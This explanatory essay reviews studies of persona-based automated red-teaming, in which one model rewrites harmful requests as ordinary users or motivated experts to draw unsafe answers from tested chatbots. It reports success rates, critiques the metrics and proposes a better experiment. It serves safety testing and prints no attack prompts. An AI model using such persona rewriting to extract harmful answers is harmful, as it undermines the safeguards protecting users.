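*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compare automated red-teaming with and without personas. In both studies, a language model rewrites harmful requests, and another model judges whether the tested model gave an unsafe answer. The rewriting model has no persona in the baseline. In the other versions, it plays either an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor, or an expert with a motive for causing harm. The first study tested only GPT-4o, and the second averaged results across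 six models.

| Persona of the rewriting model | Successes, 2025 | Successes, 2026 | Prompt diversity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 11% | 15.3% | 0.61 |
| Generated ordinary users, without the baseline program | 8% | 14.2% | 0.66 |
| Generated ordinary users, added to the baseline | 15% | 16.0% | 0.67 |
| Generated experts, added to the baseline | 23% | 22.3% | 0.62 |

In 2025, ordinary-user personas on their own produced more varied prompts than the baseline but fewer successes. Adding them to the baseline program produced slightly more successes than the baseline alone. Not every ordinary user fit this pattern, as two personas that the researchers wrote by hand did slightly better than the baseline in 2025 and slightly worse in 2026.

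Experts did best in both studies, but their prompts were less varied than those of ordinary users. Deng and colleagues suggest that demographic details make prompts more varied and that a stated motive makes them more successful. They also warn that the personas can be stereotypical.

The comparison cannot show whether variety helps in a safety test with simulated users. The diversity score measures only how few words the prompts share. The requests are also harmful no matter who makes them, so the test would miss answers that are harmful because of who is asking, such as the weight-loss advice to a girl recovering from anorexia.

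A success rate is a poor measure of variety in any case, because it counts the same flaw again each time. Suppose that a chatbot has several flaws, and that a randomly chosen persona triggers flaw *k* with probability *p*ₖ. In *n* conversations, the expected number of different flaws found is

(1 − (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ) + (1 − (1 − *p*₂)ⁿ) + …

Suppose two sets each contain 200 personas. In the first set, the personas are all alike, and each has a 20% chance of triggering the same flaw. In the second, the personas differ, and each of ten flaws has a 1% chance of appearing in any conversation. The first set would produce about 40 failures but reveal only one flaw, while the second would produce about 20 failures and reveal almost nine of the ten flaws. A developer would learn far more from the second set, although the first looks twice as good by failure rate.

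Software testing offers a rough analogy. In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), nine personas tested websites, and only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one persona. Security personas found most of the security holes, and accessibility personas found most of the navigation problems. These personas resemble job descriptions more than different kinds of customers. Some of the low overlap may also be chance, since two runs of the same persona would not find exactly the same bugs.

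No published safety test seems to have changed only the set of personas and compared the failures found. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) presents more realistic users for benchmarks with fixed goals, but those benchmarks test whether an AI agent completes harmless tasks. Paglieri and colleagues compared sets of personas in their product tests, but used imaginary products and ordinary planning problems. *CompanionSafe* compared four models playing the same personas.

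The missing experiment would not be very difficult to run. A tester could run 200 conversations between the same chatbot and each of three sets of users: personas written for the test, personas drawn at random from a large collection, and 200 copies of a single persona. The model playing the users, the instructions, the starting situations and the judge would stay the same. People would then group the failures by flaw. The conversations with the copied persona would show how many different flaws turn up by chance, without any variation in persona.

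The starting situations are the hardest part of swapping in new personas. In *CompanionSafe*, GPT-4o writes each situation for a particular persona, so it may not fit a new one. If the tester rewrites the situations as well, a difference in results could come from either the personas or the situations. If the situations are vague enough to suit anyone, many conversations may never reach a topic on which the chatbot could fail.
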